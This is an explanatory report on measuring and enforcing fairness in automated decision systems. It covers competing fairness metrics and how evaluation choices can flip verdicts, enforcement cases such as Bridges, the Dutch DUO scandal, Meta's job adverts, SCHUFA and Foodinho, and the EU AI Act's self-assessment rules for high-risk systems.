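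Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, involves imagining the same applicant in another group. For an applicant from group A with characteristics x, it requires:

P(S(A) = 1 | x, A) = P(S(B) = 1 | x, A)

S(A) is the software's decision about the applicant as a member of group A, and S(B) is its decision if the applicant had belonged to group B. In the second case, the characteristics that group membership influences also change, but the applicant's other background factors stay the same.

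One example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A price based on car colour alone overcharges them, even though the insurer never looks at ethnicity. In a simple linear model, including ethnicity corrects the error. Leaving out a sensitive characteristic can therefore make a system less fair, although many people assume it is the safe course.

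Kusner and colleagues argue that their approach makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant. It replaces the recorded outcome with the part of it that group membership did not cause. But someone must first supply a causal model, which they admit takes strong assumptions. If one employer believes that ethnic origin affects where people live, and so how punctual they are, while another treats punctuality as purely personal, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same software is fair.

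### Choices that remain after choosing a measure

Even if the retailer settles on selection rates and the four-fifths threshold, it still has to decide which groups to compare. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the software selects 45 majority men, 45 majority women, 45 minority men and 30 minority women. Women's selection rate is 0.83 of men's, and minority applicants' rate is 0.83 of majority applicants', so the software passes both comparisons. But minority women's rate is only 0.67 of majority men's, which is below the threshold. A retailer that checked sex and ethnic origin only separately could honestly report a pass.

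The cut-off matters just as much. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower than group A's.

| Lowest score that the software selects | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard deviation below A's average | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| A's average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation above A's average | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

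The same scores pass the fairness test if the retailer uses them only to reject the weakest applicants, but fail if it uses them to select the strongest. Even the passing result looks worse when measured by rejection rates, because the software rejects 31% of group B and 16% of group A. If a retailer's recruiters read only the top fifth of CVs, it needs a test at that cut-off, but a developer's brochure may well report a test at a different one.

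Measures that depend on who is "qualified" have a deeper problem, because someone has to decide who is. In the example with 1,000 applicants in each group, the "qualified" label might come from managers' past ratings, and managers might have underrated 100 people in group B who were in fact good at the job. Group B would then have 300 qualified applicants, not 200. The software would select the same 160 as before, but only 10 of the 100 underrated people, because it treats them as unqualified. Its true positive rate would be 57% in group B, against 80% in group A, so a tool that passed on equal opportunity would now fail with the same selections.

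The label was also doubtful in the COMPAS dispute. The data record whether the police caught someone again, which isn't quite the same as whether that person reoffended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put the share of crimes solved by police at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from the other, the measured error rates for both groups could be misleading.

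An employer also has incomplete data, because it can find out how well the people it hired did their jobs but not how well the people it rejected would have done. It might instead rely on the developer's test, but that test may use applicants from another country or for another kind of job.

Sample size can also determine the result. If 20 people from each group apply and the software selects 9 from one and 5 from the other, the ratio of selection rates is 0.56, which fails the four-fifths rule. But a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time by chance alone, so the difference is not statistically significant. The retailer would need roughly 90 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between selection rates of 45% and 25%. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 45% and 44.5% differ significantly, even though their ratio of 0.99 easily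 passes the four-fifths rule. A company that may choose between the ratio and the significance test after seeing its data can often pass one of them.

### How often the choices change the verdict

The clearest measurement comes from Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*. They used US census data to predict which low-income people had public health insurance, and built 61,440 versions of the model by combining ordinary design decisions. They evaluated each version in 28 ways without changing the model or its predictions. They used the same fairness measure throughout, the largest difference between racial groups in either the true or the false positive rate. It runs from 0 (perfectly fair by this measure) to 1.

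The 28 evaluations differed in whether they compared white people with everyone else or compared each racial group separately, whether they left out certain groups, and whether they tested everyone or only a subset, such as US citizens or residents of Los Angeles. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. Each of these models would pass at least one evaluation and fail at least one other at any pass mark between 0.1 and 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when Simson and colleagues tested everyone and compared every group, and a perfect 0 under the most favourable evaluation.

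These figures probably overstate how often honest assessors would disagree. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so some of the extreme results may depend on a few people. The study also compares the best of 28 evaluations with the worst, rather than two that careful assessors would be likely to choose. But a company looking for a pass needs only one favourable evaluation. Merging the small groups is not a reliable fix, because the study found that this can hide how a model treats them.

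There is less evidence on what companies actually do. The best recent source is *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors involved in testing American credit models for discrimination. Some lenders compared selection rates or average scores between groups. One instead checked whether the model's predictions would widen the historical gap in default rates between, for example, Black and white borrowers, and considered the model low-risk if they did not. A model could pass that check and still approve far fewer Black applicants.

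Lenders also differed in how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller disparity. Some developed thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Most interviewees described a much weaker search, in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. One recalled modellers who objected to a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score. Another pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining them, yet would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

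The interviews don't show how often a different fairness measure would have reversed a verdict. Of the more than 100 people invited, 35 took part, so the sample may lean towards people who take the work seriously. If so, practice elsewhere in the industry may be worse.

One remedy is to make assessors commit to a plan before they see the results. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, does this by publicly registering its hypotheses and a list of what it will not test. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the draft European standard on bias would have developers justify a measure and fix their tolerances before testing. Committing in advance would stop a company from trying 28 evaluations and reporting the best, but a developer who already knows that base rates differ could still choose equalised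 odds at the outset to avoid the selection-rate ratio, which is bound to look bad.

### Whether a controller may choose any measure

A controller could argue that because several measures are valid and no tool can satisfy them all, it may choose whichever it likes. Kasirzadeh and Clifford raise a similar concern, writing that if the law's idea of fairness came down to these measures, controllers would have "a high degree of liberty" in claiming to be fair.

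The conclusion does not follow from the mathematics. The theorems show that any realistic tool will fail at least one measure when base rates differ, but not that all the failures are equally serious. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict. The theorems also don't justify leaving out the measures a tool fails. The retailer could copy the whole table of results for groups A and B into its impact assessment, since all the figures come from the same data, and explain why it gave more weight to some than to others.

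Context narrows the choice as well. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) lists considerations that researchers have proposed for choosing a measure, including whether a reliable record of the right answer exists, whether base rates differ, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether regulations already apply. In hiring, a wrongful rejection denies the applicant a job, which is a good reason to look at equal opportunity. But the record of who was "qualified" is often poor, so there is also good reason not to rely on that measure alone. Two careful assessors could still disagree about how far to trust the managers' ratings, but neither could justify ignoring the question.

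Discrimination law sets firmer limits. EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. If software deducts points because someone is a woman, meeting a fairness measure does not make that lawful. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

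If groups A and B differ in ethnic origin, selection rates of 45% and 24% would very probably count as a particular disadvantage. The retailer could use equalised odds as part of its justification, but it would also have to defend its definition of "qualified" and explain why it could not use a less harmful tool. Ruling out a less harmful tool may be hard, because Simson and colleagues found many models with similar performance and very different fairness scores.

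A company's own criterion for fairness does not always prevail. Meta argued before the French equality body that Facebook's algorithm for delivering job advertisements simply tries to reach the people most interested in each one. The French body still found the practice discriminatory in October 2025, as its Dutch counterpart had in February, Napolitano reports.

The law still leaves the assessor considerable discretion. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to an open-ended standard than a clear rule. EU law sets no general threshold, such as a four-fifths ratio, so the retailer must judge for itself how large a gap is too large.

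The United States has a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, but its federal agencies are abandoning the doctrine behind it. Under that doctrine, disparate impact, a gap in selection rates matters legally even when nobody intended it. It is the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The Education Department dropped it in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, reasoning that the doctrine exceeds the agency's authority and in effect makes companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These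 are almost certainly the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

Lending is a useful test of how far law can narrow the choice, because American lenders have been under anti-discrimination laws for about fifty years and regulators routinely inspect them. Every interviewee at a covered institution described a team responsible for fair lending, and procedures for testing models were nearly universal. When the consumer finance regulator indicated that lenders could estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, many of them adopted the method. (That regulator has since removed disparate impact from its own lending rule, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering it.)

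Where regulators gave no number, each lender chose its own, and some interviewees wished someone would give them one. One engineer said firms tested mostly for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Black and colleagues report that when the fair lending team did find a less discriminatory model, an executive could decide it was not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original.

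## What regulators, courts and outside investigators found when they checked

Besides publishing guidance, a supervisory authority can order a company to hand over its impact assessment under Article 58 of the GDPR. It can also enter the company's premises and audit its processing, then order changes or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Breaching the fairness principle can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is twice the maximum for skipping an impact assessment. The retailer with the CV-screening software might fear a ban more than a fine, because a ban would force it to find another way to read 20,000 applications.

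Authorities examine only a small part of what controllers do. The European Commission, in its 2024 report on the GDPR, counted more than 20,000 investigations that authorities had opened on their own initiative and over 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion. Authorities were receiving more than 100,000 complaints a year. The campaign group noyb, which files many complaints, calculated that about 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That percentage makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because some complaints are unfounded and others end in a settlement. The totals cover all kinds of data protection cases, from unwanted marketing emails to data leaks, so they don't show how often authorities examined an AI system.

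France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has roughly 300 staff. In 2024 it received 17,772 complaints and carried out 321 inspections. The Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, also deals with children's rights and police conduct. It has 262 staff and 650 local delegates, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). For a 2024 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people at data protection authorities in all 27 member states, and many said their authorities lacked money, staff and technical expertise.

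An authority with limited staff can still examine one industry before anyone complains, as the UK's ICO did in 2023 and 2024 when it audited developers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, which the ICO considered too inaccurate for monitoring bias. A retailer relying on a developer's bias report could not have discovered these problems by reading it. But these audits, too, covered tools that were already on the market, and companies could decline to take part.

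### Voluntary codes and certificates

The GDPR also provides for voluntary outside checks. Under Articles 40 and 41, a trade association can draft a code of conduct and ask a supervisory authority to approve it. An accredited body then monitors the private companies that join the code and can suspend or exclude those that break it. Under Articles 42 and 43, an accredited certifier or the supervisory authority can examine a processing operation against approved criteria and certify it for up to three years. The company remains fully responsible for complying with the law.

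Companies have used codes of conduct and certification mainly for purposes other than AI. In 2021, the Belgian and French authorities approved the first two codes to cover several EU countries, both for cloud providers. In 2022, the EDPB approved the first EU-wide certification scheme, Europrivacy, which covers many kinds of data processing. A retailer could apply to have its CV screening certified, but the certificate would cover only that retailer's screening, not other companies' use of the same software. It would also provide little information about bias unless the criteria specified which groups to compare and how large a gap was acceptable.

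### Face recognition in South Wales

One of the most detailed public examinations of an impact assessment comes from a British case about the police, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and almost immediately deleted the images that didn't match. When it found a match, an officer checked it. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, sued with the support of the organisation Liberty. He lost on every ground in 2019, but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

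The force's impact assessment explained how the system worked, acknowledged that people might find it intrusive, discussed the right to private life and concluded that the use was lawful. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the rules left individual officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. One category on the watchlist, people "where intelligence is required", could include anyone of interest to the police. The judges held that because the assessment had started from the wrong legal conclusion, it had not properly assessed the risks to people or the measures to reduce them.

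The Information Commissioner, who took part in the case, criticised the impact assessment for ignoring possible racial and gender bias. The judges said this fell outside the ground of appeal, so they didn't decide whether an impact assessment is unlawful merely because it leaves bias out.

The question of bias arose under a different law, the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might affect different groups. The force did an initial equality assessment in April 2017, which raised no concerns, and never did another. In court, it relied on evidence from a police constable who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias.

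| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct alerts | 64 (34%) | 18 (18%) |
| False alerts | 124 (66%) | 84 (82%) |

An alert about a woman was about half as likely to be correct as one about a man, so the software failed predictive parity. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the alerts were independent, but they were not quite independent, because many of the false alerts for women involved just two people on the watchlist with very generic faces.

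The table also cannot show the false positive rate, the share of innocent passers-by who set off an alert. To calculate it, the force would have needed to know how many men and women walked past without setting off an alert, but it had deleted their data to protect their privacy. The ethnicity figures had the same problem. The constable classed 98.5% of the people behind the false alerts as "white north European", which means little unless the crowd's ethnic makeup is known.

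The manufacturer, NEC, would not release its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. An NEC manager testified that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not settle the disagreement, and noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. They ruled that the force had broken the law because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, either by itself or through independent verification. NEC's secrecy did not excuse the force, because it could not delegate its duty. Having an officer check each match was not enough either, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

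The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and the force did not appeal. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested newer software for the South Wales and London police. At the recommended cut-off for a match, it found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups, but at looser cut-offs the software falsely matched Black people more often. The police could therefore have had the technology independently tested all along.

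A private employer has no public sector equality duty, so an applicant could not win against the retailer on the same ground. The applicant might instead argue that a controller which never tested its software cannot meet the requirement in Article 5(2) of the GDPR to demonstrate fairness. *Bridges* gives that argument some support by analogy, but the court did not decide the point.

### The Dutch student finance agency

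Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and the government agency that pays it, DUO, checks whether they have really moved out. From 2013 to 2022, DUO used an algorithm to help choose which students to investigate. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnic origin as a criterion.

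In June 2023, Dutch journalists asked lawyers about several hundred students whom DUO had accused of fraud, and found that nearly all had a migration background. The education minister suspended the algorithm. The ministry commissioned an investigation from PwC, which concluded in 2024 that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and the minister apologised. In November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority also found DUO's approach discriminatory and illegal, because the agency had no objective justification for its criteria. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

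DUO could have questioned its criteria at any point in those ten years. Measuring their effect would have been harder, because DUO did not record students' origins. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, later measured it using figures from the national statistics office. The case also shows how late a regulator's findings can come, since the authority published its conclusion more than a year after the algorithm went out of use.

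### Facebook's job adverts

Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, had no access to Meta's systems, so it tested Facebook by buying adverts. According to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), it asked only that the adverts be shown to adults in a given country and let the algorithm choose which adults. The complainants' lawyer, Berty Bannor, said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the adverts were for real jobs listed on the recruitment site Indeed and used gender-neutral wording and pictures.

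Global Witness placed job adverts with Meta without targeting them by gender. Across six countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw an advert for a mechanic, and women 78.6% of those who saw one for a preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist, Ekklesia reported. Meta replied that it did not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, but that did not answer the complaint, because the gap had appeared without such targeting.

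The tests showed who saw the adverts, but not why. Facebook was trying to reach people who would click, and men may click on mechanics' jobs more often. Other advertisers may also have bid more for women's attention. Under equality law, the complainants did not need to prove the cause. The Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, accepted the tests as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination, which left Meta to disprove it. The Institute reasoned that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it, and had not shown that it did either, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

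This is a promising model for outside review. Global Witness needed only an advertising account, and once it had produced a plausible result, Meta's failure to show any monitoring counted against Meta. The institute did not accept every claim, and found no age discrimination even though the adverts had also reached some age groups more than others, as Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı.

Meta rejected the French equality body's similar decision in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Napolitano reports that Meta had defended its algorithm by comparing it to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The comparison is weak because people choose which magazines they read, but users who weren't shown the advert for the mechanic's job hadn't chosen to miss it. Discrimination law also protects access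 to work much more strongly than access to adverts for running shoes.

The French body gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Dotto explains in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch decision is not legally binding, though a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further. Global Witness had also asked the data protection authorities in both countries to examine whether Meta processed data fairly, but both rulings came from equality bodies. When it made similar complaints in the UK after a 2021 test there, Global Witness called for companies to publish assessments of discrimination risks, with an independent regulator overseeing their response.

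In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to change its algorithm to show housing adverts to a more balanced audience. The settlement measures balance by comparing each group's share of an advert's views with its expected share, based on who is eligible to see the advert. If men and women should each receive half the views, but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is 0.1. Among adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance between the sexes of no more than 0.1.

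Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks whether Meta meets these targets. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse the total views for each group. Guidehouse repeats the calculation but has little means of checking whether the totals are right.

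Imana and colleagues ran the same real adverts in pairs, with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the variance, but the adverts reached fewer different people for the same money. The official reviewer receives no information about costs, so it could not have noticed this. The researchers also point out that the settlement counts views rather than people. If Facebook showed an advert once each to 500 men and five times each to 100 women, the variance between the sexes could be zero, and an external reviewer that only recalculates the agreed measure would report a perfect result.

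### A credit score at the Court of Justice

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against the company. She challenged that decision in court, and the German judges referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

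SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision, so the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions did not apply to SCHUFA. The Court rejected this in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, responsibility for the score would fall on the bank, which could not explain it, and the agency that could would have no duty to do so.

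The Court did not examine whether the score was accurate or fair to different groups. But the ruling makes it harder for a developer to conclude that its own role is merely technical. If the retailer's recruiters never look below the top fifth of the ranking, the developer of the CV software may be the one making the decision. The same could be true if recruiters look further down but nearly always follow the score, a habit Zuiderveen Borgesius describes as automation bias.

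In related cases about SCHUFA decided the same day, the Court also held that national courts must be able to fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint. If a regulator wrongly accepts a company's account, the person who complained can therefore ask a judge to review the decision, though few people would go to that trouble over a single refusal of credit.

### Foodinho's riders

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, used an "excellence score" to decide which riders could book the best shifts first. The score depended partly on ratings from customers and businesses. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected the company as part of its own inquiry into delivery platforms and fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021.

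Foodinho had not done an impact assessment. It argued that it did not need one, although it was using new technology to score some 19,000 riders who depended on the company for work. The Garante also found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system, ensured that its results were accurate, or given riders a way to contest them. It ordered the company to check for errors and prevent discrimination arising from the ratings. For example, customers might give riders lower ratings because of their origin, and the resulting scores would affect the riders' shifts.

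The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the platform automatically sent him a message deactivating his account. In November 2024, it fined the company €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data. Among other violations, Foodinho was still using automated systems to score riders and assign orders without adequate safeguards, despite the first fine. It had also unlawfully used face recognition to check riders' identities, a practice the Garante banned.

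### Which cases come to light

These cases don't provide a failure rate. They became public because a campaigner sued, journalists investigated, a borrower refused to give up or a regulator happened to examine an industry with problems, while checks that find nothing wrong attract little attention.

Employees who know how a system works are another source, and they can make accusations that a rejected applicant could hardly make. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports that former staff of a start-up in Alsace, France, accused the company of building recruitment software that rejected women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies the accusation.

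American workers have similar difficulties. Allwork.Space's *Meta Layoff Case Shows Why Workplace AI Discrimination Is So Difficult* (2026) reports that a widely predicted wave of lawsuits over AI at work has not arrived, partly because workers often don't know how their employers use AI. Many have also signed away their right to sue in court. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence that the systems are fair.

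*Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, a survey for the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch equality body, found that 12% of employers used algorithms of their own to select applicants and 12% used them to assess applicants. Employers hardly checked their systems for fairness, so most of these employers would not know whether their systems were fair.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

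Amsterdam built software called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look for errors or fraud, and stopped using it after the city itself found a problem. *MIT Technology Review*, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation.

The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and left out nationality and gender. When they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. They reweighted the cases in the training data, which reduced the gap. In 2023, the city tried the software on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications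 that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

After its laboratory tests, Amsterdam ran a limited trial, compared the software with its caseworkers and measured errors for different groups again. These checks showed that the software was still biased. If the city had stopped at the laboratory results, it could honestly have reported finding and correcting a bias. Amsterdam was also able to investigate an application to find out whether a flag had been wrong, which the retailer cannot do for the applicants it rejects.

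Politics also favored stopping. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so another unfair welfare algorithm would have badly damaged the city's elected leaders. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from early on. Stopping was relatively easy, because the caseworkers were still there to do the job and no customers were waiting for the product. The city had also built the software itself, so no supplier could withhold the training data, as NEC had done in South Wales.

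## How the EU AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves

Amsterdam could test Smart Check thoroughly because it had built the software itself, but the retailer buys its CV-screening software and depends on the developer's testing. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the developer, or "provider". Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including recruitment, education, credit, welfare and policing. Systems for these uses are normally high-risk, so the provider must examine its data for bias, test and document the system, and keep monitoring it after the sale. For almost all of these uses, the provider also decides whether it has met the requirements.

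*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording. The amendments come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Under the amendments, the duties on hiring systems start on 2 December 2027.

### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

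A provider can take its system out of the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) allows this in four situations:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human judgement
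- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work. Scoring CVs is almost certainly profiling, so the retailer's software would be high-risk. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt.

Software that summarises each CV in three lines is harder to classify. Its developer could call this preparatory work. But if a summary mentions "frequent changes of employer", a recruiter may reject the applicant without opening the CV, and the software has done much of the evaluating. The developer is the first to decide whether that counts as profiling. If it decides that the system is exempt, it escapes both the duty to examine its data for bias and the Act's accuracy requirement, which, as *Is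 your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out, applies directly only to high-risk systems.

The developer must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the national governments both refused in March 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The final regulation kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the form, including a short summary of why the developer considers the system exempt. The developer must still state which of the four situations it relies on, so a journalist could find out that a developer calls its CV summariser's work "preparatory", but not the reasons for this.

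An authority that doubts a provider's classification of a system can investigate, reclassify the system and fine the provider if it misclassified the system on purpose, but the authority would first have to pick that system out of the database.

### Examining the data for bias

Article 10 is the Act's most direct binding rule on bias for providers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes. It applies to the data providers use to train and test the system. They must look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against those they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

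Some of this would help the retailer's applicants. The provider has to state its assumptions about what the data measure, so a developer that trained its software on managers' ratings would have to say that it treats those ratings as a record of who was good at the job. The provider must also take account of the place and setting where customers will use the system. A developer that trained its software on American office workers could not sell it for hiring shop staff in Germany without considering how the two settings differ. If the developer had trained and tested it on applicants to German shops, the software would be presumed to meet this last requirement under Article 42, even if those shops had hired unfairly for years.

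Article 10 doesn't specify which groups to compare, which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but doesn't specify those either. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but in practice the provider does.

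To find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can test for bias related to them more easily. The 2024 version of the Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, such as the retailer, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They can use it now, well before the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

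The processing must be strictly necessary, and the developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit who can see the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. No other party may receive or access them. These conditions protect applicants, but they could also hinder external review. Read strictly, they would stop a developer from giving the data to an independent auditor, who would then have to work from totals, as Guidehouse does with Meta's adverts. A regulator that investigated two years after a bias test might find that the developer had lawfully deleted the data behind it.

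Article 4a removes a common excuse for not testing, and it might have helped the Dutch student finance agency, which had no record of students' origins. But it explicitly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias, so the retailer may choose whether to test its own use of the software.

### Declaring conformity

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring systems, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the instructions, which fit into three sentences. The provider:

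1. verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with Article 17
2. examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements
3. verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation

The developer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it. The mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, would mean only that the developer had examined its own work and taken legal responsibility for the result, though the retailer might easily assume that someone outside the company had approved the software. A developer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

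Annex VI involves no outsider at any stage. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, add that the provider does the assessment only once, unless the system is substantially modified. Article 72 obliges the provider to keep monitoring the system, but nobody outside routinely audits whether it does. Jacobs and his colleagues consider this a serious weakness for AI in particular, because a system that learns from use can become more biased over time, and a single inspection can't predict how it will behave. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves the organisations that do third-party assessments, so one would expect them to favour such assessments, but that doesn't affect their argument about change over time. In the retailer's case, if recruiters hire from the top fifth and the developer retrains the software on those hires,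 each version will learn from hires that the previous version helped select.

### When a notified body has to check

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU country has designated to assess products as a third party. Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need assessment by a notified body. They include face recognition in public places, software that sorts people into categories by their physical features, and emotion recognition.

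Even here, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements, or specifications that the Commission issues in their place, can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If no such standards exist, or the provider has followed only part of them, it must go to a notified body. That body audits the quality management system, reads the technical documentation, and returns for later checks that may include tests of the AI system.

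As of October 2026, standards did not exist for most of the requirements, so a provider of face recognition would need an outside assessment, the only compulsory one in Annex III. Standards would make the requirements clearer, but a provider that followed them could avoid the assessment.

The Act treats face recognition for the police more strictly. When an outside assessment is required, the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, carries it out, rather than a notified body chosen by the provider. If a police force in the EU bought software like that used in South Wales, a public authority could therefore examine the manufacturer's evidence before the force switched on the cameras.

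Different rules apply to AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. It is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and the relevant product law requires a third-party assessment. The provider follows the procedure in that law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The July regulation makes clear that a third-party assessment is not compulsory for all of these systems, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes it as such. If a product law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

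| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CV screening, and other Annex III systems apart from biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a public authority for police and migration systems | 2 December 2027 |
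| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

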